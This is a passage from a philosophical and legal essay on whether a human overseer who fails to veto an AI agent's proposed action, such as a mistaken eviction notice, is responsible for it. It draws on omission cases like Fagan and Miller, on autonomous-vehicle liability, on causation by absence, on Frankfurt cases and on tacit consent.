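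The Tindall case raises another possibility, that someone makes matters worse by discouraging another person from helping. Martin Kendall had crashed on black ice and was trying to warn other drivers, but he stopped when the police came. The police put out a warning sign, swept up debris and then left, taking the sign with them. Another car soon skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, and both drivers died. The judges accepted that discouraging a rescuer can count as making matters worse, but only if the defendant knew or should have known it would have this effect, and Tindall's widow faced a serious difficulty on that point. Similarly, an accounts clerk might stop checking eviction notices on hearing that Dana now oversees the agent. If the landlord knows this and gives Dana no time to check them, the landlord has removed a protection the tenants had, rather than merely failing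 to add one.

### Why criminal law requires a duty

Many people fail to stop the notice at noon on Thursday, including Dana, every other manager with a login, the landlord and perhaps someone at the bank. If the criminal law punished everyone who could have prevented a harm, it would punish most of them, and nobody could know in advance which harms to look out for. People would also have far less control over their own time than under a law that only forbids causing harm. English and Canadian courts therefore convict someone for an omission only if that person had a legal duty to act, as Ziff (1984) explains in *A Comment on R. v. Miller*.

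Germany and Switzerland put the requirement in their codes. Under section 13 of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998), failing to prevent a result is a crime only if the person was legally responsible for preventing it and the omission is equivalent to bringing it about by a positive act. Under Article 11 of the *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937*, the duty can come from, for example, the law, a contract, a shared risk people have entered voluntarily, or the creation of a risk. The omission must also be as culpable as the corresponding act would have been.

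Dana could have a duty from two of these sources, because setting up the agent creates a risk and an employment contract may require Dana to review the agent's proposals. The contract is a less secure source in some countries. Ziff noted in 1984 that it was doubtful under Canadian law whether failing to perform a contract could make someone criminally liable.

Delegation can also extend an owner's duties to someone else. Some German offences apply only to people in a special position, such as the owner of a business. Under section 14, if the owner commissions someone to manage all or part of the business, these offences can apply to the manager as well. So a landlord who hands management of the flats to Dana may give Dana some of the landlord's own duties. The section doesn't release the landlord from those duties. It covers only delegation to people, so a manager who has an AI agent check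 arrears can't make the agent answerable to a court for that work.

Although sending a mistaken eviction notice isn't normally a crime, the criminal cases are useful because judges have had to decide exactly what people did when they left something alone.

### A car on a policeman's foot

In August 1967, a London constable, David Morris, told Vincent Fagan to park closer to the kerb. Fagan drove forward and stopped with a wheel on Morris's left foot. Morris told him to get off, but Fagan swore and told him he could wait. The engine stopped, and Fagan reversed off only after several more requests. Morris's big toe was swollen and bruised.

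The full law report appears in Watson's *Criminal Law (Law Moderations) Preparatory work* (2020). The magistrates convicted Fagan of assaulting a constable. On his first appeal, the court couldn't tell whether he had driven onto the constable's foot deliberately, but it had no doubt that he had deliberately left the car there. This caused a legal difficulty because all the High Court judges who heard the next appeal agreed that a mere omission can't be an assault and that the guilty intention has to exist at the same time as the act. If the act was driving onto the foot, Fagan may not have intended harm when he did it, and by the time he did intend harm, he was only failing to move the car.

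Mr Justice James, for the majority, held that the act was still going on. Fagan stayed in the driver's seat, switched off the ignition, kept the wheel on the foot and said he meant to leave it there. James saw no difference in principle between this and stepping on someone's toe and staying there. He contrasted Fagan with a motorist who accidentally runs someone over and then, wanting the victim to suffer, refuses to help. That motorist's act is complete, though its results continue.

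Mr Justice Bridge dissented, although he thought Fagan had behaved disgracefully. He said Fagan had done "precisely nothing" after the wheel came to rest, and the car stayed there by its own weight. In his view, a person who keeps a foot on someone's toe is pressing down on it, but Fagan had only failed to use the controls. Bridge also pointed out that the lower court had found that Fagan "allowed" the wheel to remain.

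Bridge seems to describe what happened better, though the result isn't necessarily better. Turning off the ignition made no difference to the pressure, and a driver sitting in the seat doesn't press a tyre into the road.

The continuing-act approach would have strange results for AI agents. If Dana's act of starting the agent lasts as long as the agent runs, then Dana has been acting since Monday, even while asleep. On James's reasoning, that act might become wrongful when the bank phones and Dana decides to let the notice go out. Yet if the agent had finished its run on Wednesday and left the notice in the mail server's queue, Dana's act would look complete, and leaving the notice there would be a mere omission. Which program holds the notice seems too small a difference to turn an act into an omission.

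### A trap and a burning mattress

An older case that Ziff describes resembles Dana's more closely. In *Green v Cross* (1910), a farmer set traps for vermin and one morning found a dog caught in one. He went to ask a neighbour whether the dog was his, came back, did some chores and only then told the police, who released the dog after about two hours. The magistrates dismissed a charge of cruelty, but a majority of the appeal judges held that he could be guilty if he hadn't taken proper steps once he knew. The dissenting judge thought it a "perversion of language" to call the delay a positive act of ill-treatment, though he accepted that the answer might differ if someone left an animal in pain by failing to do something trivial.

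The trap did what the farmer set it to do but caught the wrong animal, much as the eviction agent has picked the wrong tenant. But clicking Stop is trivial, while freeing a frightened dog might get a person bitten.

In *R v Miller* (1983), a man squatting in an empty house fell asleep while smoking and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire, and he received six months in prison for arson. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction by treating everything he did, from lying down with the cigarette to leaving the mattress, as a single act. The House of Lords thought that either this theory or a duty theory would support the conviction, but preferred the duty theory because juries would find it easier to follow.

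Lord Diplock said that someone who becomes aware that their own act has created a risk to another person's property must take the steps within their power to prevent or reduce the damage, even if they did not realise the danger when they acted. They can be guilty if they fail to do so and have the state of mind that the crime requires. Ziff reads this as a duty to take reasonable steps, not to guarantee that no damage will follow. Miller said he had nothing to put the fire out with, but he could have called the fire brigade.

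This avoids the trouble with *Fagan*, because nobody has to argue that Dana is still starting the agent on Thursday, or that it matters which program holds the letter. Dana created the danger, learned of it at half past eleven and could have removed it with one click. The same reasoning doesn't support blaming Dana for a lapse, since Miller's duty began when he saw the mattress, and in Missed Dana doesn't know that anything is wrong. A duty to look for dangers would have to come from somewhere else, such as Dana's contract. The reasoning also wouldn't apply to a manager who had no part in creating the danger.

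### Drivers who did not take over

Court cases involving automated vehicles are closer to default-proceed, because the car carries on unless the driver intervenes. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver, whose job was to take over when necessary, was streaming a television show. Htin reports in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received three years' probation.

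Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge", who absorbed blame for the system's design. The complaint has some force, since only the driver faced a criminal charge, but Uber's settlement means the company didn't escape every consequence. Htin's broader objection is that breaches are inevitable if a law requires people to supervise in a way they can't reliably manage. Htin would therefore hold companies negligent if they put someone in an oversight role without designing the work for human abilities. The argument might excuse a driver who looked at the road all day and missed a single failure, but not one who was watching television.

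In *Benavides v Tesla*, a case over Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, the jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. The verdict came in August 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the driver, George McGee, was bending down to look for a dropped phone in April 2019 when he drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

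McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to CBT News, and Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. The jury disagreed and ordered the company to pay about $42.6 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's bill was far larger than its share of fault might suggest because most of it was punitive. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and on 9 July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief urging the appeal court to throw out the verdict.

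If the verdict survives, companies will find it hard to argue that a human's duty to intervene removes their own responsibility for the machine. Overseers would still be held responsible too, since McGee's share of the fault was twice Tesla's. But we can't infer much from either case about someone like Dana. McGee was driving his own car, and the Uber driver was behind the wheel on a public road, where everyone knows that inattention can kill. A court could apply the handbrake reasoning and treat each driver's failure to act as part of driving. A manager who inherits an eviction agent and never opens its message has not started anything, so the main question would be what the job required.

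### What a duty changes

English law can punish a failure to act. Lord Diplock blamed the mistaken belief that it can't on the term *actus reus*, or guilty act, which lawyers use for the outward part of a crime and which suggests that a crime requires movement. The majority in *Fagan* found an act, while the House of Lords in *Miller* accepted that a failure to act could be enough where there was a duty. The approach in *Miller* suits overseers better, because a landlord can make Dana's silence a serious breach by making Dana responsible for checking each notice, without having to treat the silence as a click.

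An omission that breaches a duty can be as culpable as an act and still differ from one. The Swiss code allows a conviction for an omission only if it is as culpable as an act, yet it also lets the court reduce the sentence, as the German code does. A duty to prevent harm usually requires only reasonable steps and, judging by Hanna's mountain road example, doesn't permit someone to harm another person to fulfil it.

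People can also meet a duty to act by having someone else do it. If a gas leak calls Dana away at ten to twelve, Dana can ask a colleague to read the proposal and stop it if the figures look wrong. But asking a colleague not to approve false notices wouldn't make it acceptable for Dana to knowingly approve one.

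## Whether a veto would have mattered, and whether the overseer could know

Even if Dana's job requires checking every notice, Dana isn't necessarily responsible for each one that goes out. The Stop button may not work, stopping the notice may also require a second person's veto, or Dana may never have seen the message. Even in Tolerated, where Dana read the proposal and the button worked, some philosophers deny that Dana's silence caused anything.

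### Whether a missing veto is a cause

If Dana had clicked Stop, the tenant wouldn't have received the notice. According to the simplest counterfactual theory of causation, that makes Dana's silence a cause. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) defended a more elaborate counterfactual theory and accepted that absences can be causes, as when a lack of food causes hunger.

But the same reasoning applies to everyone who could have intervened. If the King had telephoned the landlord at ten to twelve and asked for a delay, the notice would presumably have stayed where it was. Beebee (2004) points out that, on this reasoning, one cause of a woman drinking coffee in Mexico City is that Beebee didn't shoot her before she put the kettle on.

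Lewis accepted this result. He observed that an absence of nerve gas is keeping us all alive, and that we don't mention it because there are many reasons not to say something true. For example, it may be irrelevant or everyone may already know it. On this view, the King's silence did help to cause the eviction notice, but it would be odd to mention it. But if someone asked directly whether the King had caused the notice, most people would say "no" rather than "yes, but that's hardly worth mentioning".

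Another reply is that an absence counts as a cause only if something should have been there. Beebee discusses a neighbour, Flora, who usually waters the orchids next door and then stops. We blame the orchids' death on Flora's failure to water them, not on everyone else's, because only hers departs from what normally happens. An omission can also stand out because it breaks a moral or legal norm. We single out a park ranger who fails to inspect a rotten tree, even on the ranger's first day, because inspecting trees is part of the job. What people could have known also matters. It sounds silly to say that a drug company caused an injury by not warning of a side effect that nobody could have foreseen.

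These norms fit the way people would talk about Dana. The office expects Dana to stop bad notices and expects nothing of the King. If no one could have discovered the bank's error before noon, we would also be less inclined to say that Dana's silence caused the notice.

Beebee thinks this is a good account of how people ordinarily talk but a poor account of causation. Two managers might disagree about whether Dana should have checked the bank statements, but it would be strange if they were therefore disagreeing about what caused a letter to arrive. Beebee concludes that absences can explain events but never cause them. "The notice went out because Dana didn't stop it" is true as an explanation, since we learn from it that the notice's history contains no veto. An employer investigating the mistake could probably rely on such explanations without using the word "cause".

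Sarah McGrath, by contrast, makes norms part of causation by omission. *Absence and Abnormality* (Vaassen 2022) summarises her proposal as saying that an absence causes an outcome if the outcome depends on it in the usual way and the missing event would have been a normal way to prevent that outcome. If my plants wither, my failure to water them is a cause and Jeff Bezos's isn't, because it would be bizarre for him to water them. McGrath allows many kinds of standard, including morality, local custom and what a device is for, so an alarm clock's failure to ring can cause someone to be late. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard 2016) offers experimental evidence that norms guide which omissions people select as causes.

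On McGrath's proposal, Dana's silence causes the notice because clicking Stop is the normal way to prevent one. This holds even if nobody in the office has vetoed anything for a year, since the click needs to be normal by only one of the standards in force, and it is normal by the standards of Dana's job. But with so many standards allowed, a determined critic could probably find one that makes nearly anybody's silence a cause. The other managers with a login pose a difficulty, because whether their silence also caused the notice seems to depend on whether the office has a custom of checking one another's queues.

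### Triggers and program code

One might try to avoid appealing to norms by looking at how the program works. Under default-proceed, it sends the letter when it receives no input, and one might think that an absence of input can't cause anything.

Jonathan Schaffer answers that many ordinary causes work by removing an obstacle. Vaassen explains the point with a revolver that the shooter cocks by hand. Cocking pulls the hammer back against a spring, and a catch called the sear holds it there. Pulling the trigger only moves the sear out of the way, and the spring then drives the hammer into the cartridge. The shot therefore depends on the absence of the sear from the hammer's path. Anyone who says that absences can't be causes will struggle to explain how pulling a trigger causes a gun to fire.

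So we can't dismiss Dana's silence on the ground that it sends no signal to the agent. The code is as poor a guide here as it was for the Approve button. Dana does nothing but leave the screen alone, whether the programmer writes default-proceed as "send if not vetoed" or has a timer record an approval at noon unless someone has objected, and then writes "send if approved".

But the revolver example doesn't show that Dana is like the shooter. The shooter creates the absence that fires the gun by moving a finger, whereas in Tolerated the veto is already missing when Dana sits down, and Dana leaves it that way. Schaffer's point shows that a missing veto can be part of the causal chain leading to the tenant's letter, but it doesn't settle whether Dana did harm or allowed it.

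Vaassen uses revolvers to argue against theories like McGrath's, some of which count only abnormal absences as causes. When someone pulls the trigger, the sear is supposed to stop holding the hammer back, so its not holding the hammer is normal, but still seems to cause the shot. The same problem arises in approval systems, because Dana is supposed to stay silent when a notice is correct. If only abnormal absences were causes, Dana's silence would help to cause the mistaken notices but not the correct ones, although the program treats them identically. McGrath's own version avoids this problem, because clicking Stop would be a normal way to prevent either notice.

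A double-action revolver is a harder case for McGrath's proposal. One pull of the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it, so the sear could stop the shot only by malfunctioning. Holding the hammer back is then not a normal way to prevent the shot, so the proposal implies that releasing it isn't a cause, which seems wrong. Similarly, suppose an agent drafts a notice and sends it half a second later unless it detects a veto. Nobody could normally stop a notice in half a second, so on McGrath's proposal the missing veto wouldn't be a cause. That may be right about Dana, but the program still sends the notice because its check finds no veto.

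### Sharks and broken buttons

In *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, Clarke (2011) retells a well-known case from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. John sees a child struggling in the sea, believes that he could save the child and decides not to bother. The child drowns. John doesn't know that sharks are patrolling the water and would have eaten him before he got there. Fischer and Ravizza hold, and Clarke agrees, that John may be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

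Blocked has the same structure if Dana doesn't know that the button doesn't work. Suppose Dana reads the proposal, suspects a mistake and leaves it alone out of laziness. Dana is responsible for not trying to stop the notice, and the landlord could reasonably give Dana a warning for it. But Dana isn't responsible for the notice going out, because clicking the button wouldn't have stopped it. Ill will doesn't change this. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, describes Sue, who hates the local farmers and spitefully refuses to do a rain dance that she believes could end a drought. Her refusal is nasty, but she isn't responsible for the drought.

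Harry Frankfurt's variant of the case suggests that people can be responsible for an omission even if they couldn't have done the thing they omitted. There are no sharks this time, but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would have stopped him from deciding to help if he had seriously considered it. John decides not to bother without any interference, so the monitor never steps in. John couldn't have saved the child here either, yet he does seem responsible for not doing so.

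Fischer and Ravizza explain the difference by requiring control at two stages. John's behaviour has to come from a process of his own that can respond to reasons, and what happens to the child has to depend on how John moves. The sharks prevent the second condition from being met. The monitor leaves both intact, since it plays no part in John's actual decision and nothing in the water would have stopped him. Fischer reports an earlier and simpler suggestion from Clarke and Alison McIntyre, that a person can be responsible for an omission only if they would have succeeded had they decided to act and tried.

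The simpler test is easy to apply to an approval system, because someone can click Stop on a dummy notice and see whether it still goes out. If it does, the overseers of that system can't stop a notice by vetoing it, just as John couldn't have saved the child because of the sharks.

*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* challenges attempts to separate the cases. It uses an intermediate case, in which the sharks are in a pen and someone would let them out if John jumped in. If free sharks excuse John, penned ones should too, and if penned sharks excuse him, so should the monitor. Three office cases could form the same series, and Dana can't stop the notice in any of them. In the first, the Stop button is already disconnected. In the second, it works, but a colleague would disconnect it if Dana reached for it. In the third, the colleague would phone with an irresistible reassurance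 if Dana began to have doubts.

The step from the second version to the third is probably the weak one. In the first two, Dana could decide to stop the notice but would fail. In the third, deciding to stop it would have worked, and the notice goes out because Dana never decided to. That seems a good enough reason to hold Dana responsible only in the third version, though someone who thinks responsibility always requires a real alternative won't accept it.

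### Windows too short to use

Fischer also has a version without sharks, in which the child drowns one second after John decides not to jump in. He gives the same verdict, because John couldn't have reached the child in time. Likewise, if Dana opens the message a second before noon and a click takes two seconds to register, Dana isn't responsible for the notice, however little Dana cares about the tenant.

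Most cases with short veto windows are less clear. Suppose the window lasts thirty seconds and the proposal comes with four pages of rent records. Dana has enough time to click Stop, so Dana passes the simpler test. But thirty seconds isn't enough to find out whether there is any reason to click. Fischer and Ravizza's first stage seems more useful here, because it tests whether the person, deciding as they did, could have recognized reasons to do something else. Dana could hardly have noticed the bank's error in that time.

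A company might reply that Dana could have stopped every notice that was too long to read. If stopping a notice only delays it until the afternoon, this is a fair point, and an overseer who lets unread notices through can't use lack of time as an excuse. If every stopped notice costs the landlord a month's rent and earns Dana a reprimand, the reply is much weaker. Lengthening the veto window is one way to give overseers real control, but making the consequences of a mistaken veto less severe may help as much.

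### When two people must both object

Suppose the landlord thinks managers cancel too many notices, so the landlord has the agent cancel a notice only if both Dana and a colleague, Lee, click Stop before noon. They work in separate offices and have no time to confer. Both read the mistaken notice, and neither clicks Stop.

Dana can now truthfully say that clicking Stop would have made no difference, because Lee didn't click it. Lee can say the same about Dana. If a person is responsible for an outcome only when their own veto would have prevented it, then nobody is responsible for this notice, although two people ignored it.

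Sartorio (2004) discusses a case with this structure in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*. A chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers in different rooms press their buttons at the same moment. Each decides to go on reading a magazine. Sartorio compares this with a case where one worker keeps reading but a machine controls the other button, which sticks. The worker in the second case behaved badly but seems lucky, because the stuck button means they aren't responsible for the explosion. In the first case both workers seem responsible, since it would be wrong for each worker's bad behaviour to excuse the other's when the explosion happened because of both.

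Yet Sartorio argues that the first worker's omission has the same causal role in both cases. It didn't cause the explosion when the other button stuck, because pressing one button would have been useless. It can't become a cause just because a person, rather than a machine, failed to press the other button. If two rocks hit a window together, whether my rock broke the glass doesn't depend on whether a person or a catapult threw the other one. So the worker in the first case is responsible for the explosion without having caused it.

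One could object that each omission guaranteed the explosion in the circumstances, and that anything that guarantees an outcome causes it. Sartorio thinks this would make far too many things causes. For example, we would have to say that a doctor's failure to operate caused the death of a patient whose tumour nobody could have removed.

On Sartorio's account, the pair's joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion. This failure occurs whenever at least one of them doesn't press. Each worker is responsible for the joint failure, and because it caused the explosion, each is responsible for the explosion too. Similarly, Dana's silence can guarantee a joint failure that causes the notice without itself causing the notice. Sartorio supports this with the example of a child, Suzy, who cries on learning that her grandfather will die some day. Unknown to her, he has just died. His death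 guarantees that he was mortal, and his mortality made her cry, but his death didn't.

This gives the verdict on Dana and Lee that most people would want. But Sartorio admits that it would take a fuller account of moral luck to explain exactly why a stuck button excuses someone when a lazy colleague doesn't. Sartorio (2023) still treats it as a puzzle how people who don't coordinate can be responsible for an outcome when none of them individually makes a difference to it.

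The gap matters when the second veto belongs to software. Suppose Lee is a checking program that approves nearly everything. If the program is just a machine, its failure to object resembles the stuck button, and Dana is not responsible for any notice it approves. A landlord could then excuse all of its managers by giving each one such a program. If the program is an agent, as List thinks some AI systems are, its failure looks more like the human Lee's, and Dana shares responsibility with it. It would be odd if Dana's responsibility for ignoring a notice depended on whether the software is an agent. The stuck button excuses the worker partly because it was an unforeseen accident. If Dana knows the program will never object, Dana can foresee its approval and could raise the problem with the landlord long before noon.

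The difficulty doesn't arise if either manager can cancel a notice alone. Dana or Lee could then have saved the tenant with one click, whatever the other did, so the notice could go out only if both stayed silent. Requiring both managers to object therefore makes mistakes harder to stop and lets each manager say that objecting would have been pointless.

### When the overseer never noticed

In Missed, the button works and Dana's veto alone would have been enough, but Dana never opens the message. *Vigilance and Control* calls an omission unwitting if it doesn't result from a relevant intention and the person is unaware at every relevant moment that they will omit, or are omitting, the act. It isn't obvious how anyone could deserve blame for an unwitting omission, since Dana didn't decide to ignore the tenant and nobody can decide to attend to something that hasn't crossed their mind.

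The philosopher George Sher uses the term "searchlight view" for the idea that people are responsible only for what they are aware of. Sher thinks the view is popular but mistaken. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes an example from his book in which Alessandra collects her children from school on a hot day and leaves her dog in the car. Most people would blame her, although she wasn't thinking about the dog. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Omissions* recounts a milder example from Clarke, who imagines promising his wife to buy milk on the drive home, then getting distracted and forgetting it.

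A common way to explain such blame is tracing, which means finding an earlier choice that the person made knowingly and that led to the failure. *Ignorance, Revision, and Common Sense* (2017) reports that many theorists think all blame for unwitting wrongs must derive from something earlier. Suppose Dana found the agent's notifications annoying and muted them on Monday. By Thursday Dana has no idea that a notice is waiting, but knew on Monday that muting them would make this likely. We can blame Dana for muting the notifications and, because of that, for missing the notice.

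Tracing works only if the person was at fault in making the earlier choice and could have foreseen roughly where it would lead. If the landlord told everyone to mute notifications during fire training, the fault may be the landlord's. If Dana muted a channel that had only carried lunch menus, and the landlord later moved the eviction notices there without telling anyone, the muting explains the lapse but is no reason to blame Dana.

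Sometimes there is no earlier careless choice to which the forgetting can be traced. Suppose Dana left the notifications on and planned to check the queue at half past eleven as usual, but became absorbed in a letter about the drains and forgot. Dana did nothing careless before forgetting. *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* argues that people can be to blame in some cases of this kind, so tracing can't be the whole explanation. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* instead defends a new version of tracing. A defender of tracing could look for a smaller failure, such as not setting an alarm. But people can't set an alarm for everything they might forget, and it seems contrived to say that Dana's mistake was trusting a routine that had worked for a year.

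Sher and Clarke think blame requires no earlier fault. Sher asks whether the person fell below a standard that applied to them, and whether the failure came from their own attitudes and traits. Clarke puts more weight on ability. If Dana could have remembered, had no excuse for forgetting and can reasonably be held to a standard of remembering, forgetting may be enough for blame. Clarke adds in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission* that a person can be blameworthy for a wrong done from ignorance even if they aren't blameworthy for the ignorance.

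That last claim is hard to accept if we think people should be able to avoid blame by choosing better, but it is easier to accept for someone with Dana's job. Checking the queue is a large part of what the landlord pays Dana for, and an overseer who could never be blamed for forgetting would have an excuse for almost every failure. Still, the standard has to fit human memory. Someone who forgets one notice in a year of careful checking may meet any reasonable standard, and the right response may be to fix the reminder system and not blame Dana. However, Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Forgetting and blame*, found that people usually blame someone more for a failure when that person says they forgot.

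Woollard (2010), in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, gives a reason why lapses might be easier to excuse under default-proceed than under opt-in approval. Woollard argues that people must stay alert only to those possible harms from their behaviour that would stand out to a normal person taking reasonable care, because nobody can search through every foreseeable consequence before acting. On this view, harm stands out when it would happen if the person went ahead with their plan but not otherwise. Unintended harm usually stands out in this way when a person does it, and usually doesn't when they merely allow it.

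Suppose Dana plans to spend the last half-hour before noon on the drains. The notice will go out whether Dana does that, makes tea or phones a plumber, so nothing about the plan draws attention to the tenant. But when a manager clicks Approve without reading, the harm depends on that click, because the notice goes out only if the manager clicks. If Woollard is right, reflex approval breaches the duty to stay alert more clearly than a lapse does.

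The argument depends on how the office presents the notices. A loud alert at half past eleven naming the tenant would make the harm just as noticeable under default-proceed. Designers therefore partly control which harms an overseer can reasonably overlook, and a company that hides proposals in a crowded inbox makes its overseers' lapses more excusable.

### Brain signals as vetoes

In some brain-computer interfaces, the user may have no button to press. A person with paralysis might control a robotic arm through electrodes that record brain activity. These recordings are noisy, so many devices share control with the user. For example, the user selects a cup, and software plans the reach and grip. If the arm carries on unless the user stops it, this is default-proceed with a veto window of perhaps a second or two.

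In 2017, Jens Clausen and other neuroscientists and ethicists recommended in *Science* that any partly autonomous device of this kind include a veto as an emergency stop. The user could veto with a deliberate signal such as a sideways eye movement, since some paralysed people can move their eyes reliably. A veto like this raises no new problem of principle. If the user sees that the arm is about to knock a hot drink onto a visitor and chooses not to make the eye movement, the user has omitted to stop it, just as Dana does in Tolerated.

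Other devices use signals that the user doesn't choose to send. When people notice a mistake, their own or a machine's, their brains produce an electrical response called an error-related potential within about half a second, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. In 2017, researchers at MIT and Boston University used this response to correct a robot that was sorting objects into two bins. If the robot began to reach for the wrong bin and the software detected the error signal in a person watching, the robot switched to the other bin. In systems for spelling words by brain activity, the same signal can delete a letter that the computer has just typed, which undoes the action rather than vetoing it.

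An error signal can stop the arm, but that alone doesn't make it the user's veto. A dentist may stop drilling because a patient winces or raises a hand, but only the raised hand is the patient's decision. The wince is still relevant to what the patient wants, and a good dentist pays attention to it. Likewise, an error signal usually shows that the arm did something the user didn't expect, which is often something the user didn't want.

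What a user expects can differ from what they judge to be right, though. If the arm takes a clever route to the cup, the movement may startle a user who would approve of it on reflection. If the arm has spilled tea on the same visitor every day for a week, the user may no longer be surprised, so the signal may be weak or absent even though the user objects as strongly as ever. A user who wants the visitor scalded will not see the spill as an error. It therefore seems better to treat the signal as evidence about what the user wants than as a veto. A device could pause when it detects the signal and then ask the user for a deliberate answer.

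For the same reason, the absence of an error signal normally isn't an omission. On Clarke and McIntyre's test, a person is responsible for an omission only if they would have succeeded if they had decided to act and tried. Users can't produce an error signal just by deciding to. The signal's absence may still cause the arm to continue, since the software checks for the signal and finds none.

The user may have omitted something other than the error signal. The signal appears only if a person notices the error, so a user who agreed to watch the arm and then looked away can be responsible for looking away. If the user can also stop the arm with a deliberate eye movement, failing to make one can be an omission whether or not the error signal appeared. But if the error signal is the only way to stop the arm, a user who watched carefully and produced no signal did not let the accident happen by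 staying silent.

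## When silence counts as consent

If everyone in Dana's office understands that the agent will treat an unopposed notice as approved, Dana may be agreeing to the notice by leaving it alone. On List's account, whether Dana authorised the notice in Tolerated, where Dana read it and didn't care what happened, could depend on this shared understanding.

### The chairman's question

*Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons 1979) includes an example that Simmons first published in 1976. At the end of a board meeting, the company chairman, Jones, announces that the next meeting, which everyone must attend, will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Simmons holds that the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye". He takes "tacit" to describe only how they expressed their consent, which is just as binding.

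Consent in this sense gives someone else a right to act where normally only you may, and obliges you not to interfere. Jones may now move the meeting, and the members have to turn up on Tuesday. Dana's silence could similarly authorise the landlord's system to send the notice. But it could not be consent on the tenant's behalf, so the tenant would have the same complaint even if Dana's silence met every condition for tacit consent.

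Simmons gives five conditions for treating silence as consent. Each one suggests a test for a notification from an AI agent.

| Simmons's condition | Test for the eviction notice |
|---|---|
| The person knows that the situation calls for consent | Dana has seen this proposal and knows that the agent treats silence as agreement |
| There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object | The veto window gives Dana time to check the arrears, and Dana knows where the Stop button is |
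| The end of that period is clear | The message gives the noon deadline, and the agent keeps to it |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Stopping the notice takes a click, and the click works |
| Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person | Dana won't lose the job for stopping a notice that turns out to be correct |

The first three conditions rule out silence that comes from misunderstanding what is going on, how to object or how long there is to object. Simmons illustrates the other two with a chairman who asks objectors to signal by cutting off an arm, and with a board whose traditions require objectors to do a back handspring. Requiring a twelve-page form to cancel a notice would fail the same condition as the handspring. In Blocked, silence can't be consent because the button doesn't work.

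Silence can still be consent when something discourages objection. Simmons thinks members consent even if they stay silent because Jones makes them nervous, or because he might not give them a lift to the station. Many overseers probably face a penalty worse than losing a lift but milder than losing an arm. A manager whose bonus shrinks with every cancelled notice has a reason to stay quiet that has nothing to do with the tenant, but the loss may not be extreme enough for Simmons's fifth condition to rule out consent.

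A landlord can check four of the five conditions once for all notices by inspecting the software and the office rules. But the first condition depends on what Dana knew that morning. Even a record that Dana opened the message wouldn't show that Dana read past the subject line.

### Welcomed, Tolerated and Missed

If the office meets the other conditions, Welcomed is a clear case of tacit consent. Dana knows that silence will send the letter and stays silent in order to send it.

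In Tolerated, Dana's silence probably authorises the notice too, although Quinn's emphasis on intention would separate the two cases. Simmons distinguishes consenting to something from approving of it. A board member who stays silent about a proposed Tuesday meeting only to avoid disagreeing with the majority has still consented to it, and can't get out of attending by revealing a dislike of Tuesdays. So Dana's silence can authorise the notice even though Dana is indifferent to it.

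Simmons does require that people consent intentionally, so Dana might say, "I wasn't answering the agent, I was just getting on with the post." That excuse would work for a stranger who ignored a leaflet, but it is much weaker for a manager who has read the proposal, knows that the agent takes silence for agreement and has the job of replying. Dana needed to say so if the silence wasn't meant as an answer.

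Missed fails the first condition, since Dana doesn't know there is anything to consent to. Simmons calls the idea of binding but unintentional consent a "patent absurdity". Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, disagrees and changes the chairman's example to show why. One board member starts daydreaming and misses both the announcement and the call for objections. It would be quite ordinary for a colleague to say later that anyone who didn't object consented and now has to come.

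One worry is that people could then acquire many obligations without noticing. Edward answers that consent could require being responsible for giving the sign of consent, instead of intending to give it. The daydreamer would be responsible because they could have listened. On this view, a manager who ignored the queue to watch football might have consented to the notice, while one who was evacuating the building during a gas leak would not have.

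Edward also imagines a board whose members agree, on joining, that silence after a clear call for objections will count as consent whatever they intended. It seems they could agree to this, since people can generally change their rights by consenting. Dana's contract might contain a similar clause. Her case would differ from failing to read the small print, because the contract would mention silence in general but not this tenant or this letter.

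These arguments show that an office can hold Dana to a silence that Dana didn't intend, but not that Dana consented. Simmons has a separate category for acts that bind a person as though they had consented. For example, someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to do so. This category seems to fit the daydreamer, and Dana in Missed, better than consent does, because it explains their obligation without assuming a decision that neither of them made.

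A looser definition would count Missed as consent. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, treats tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. But Cíbik is explaining what makes a government legitimate. In an office, the same definition would mean that a manager consents to everything that happens while they are asleep.

### Horses, beans and unwanted parcels

Courts usually hold that silence doesn't create a contract. In *Felthouse v Bindley*, decided by the English Court of Common Pleas in 1862, Paul Felthouse had offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that if he heard no more, he would consider the horse his. The nephew didn't reply, but when an auctioneer came to sell his farm stock, the nephew told him that the horse was already sold. The auctioneer forgot and sold it anyway. The uncle sued the auctioneer and lost, because his nephew's silence hadn't made the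 horse his.

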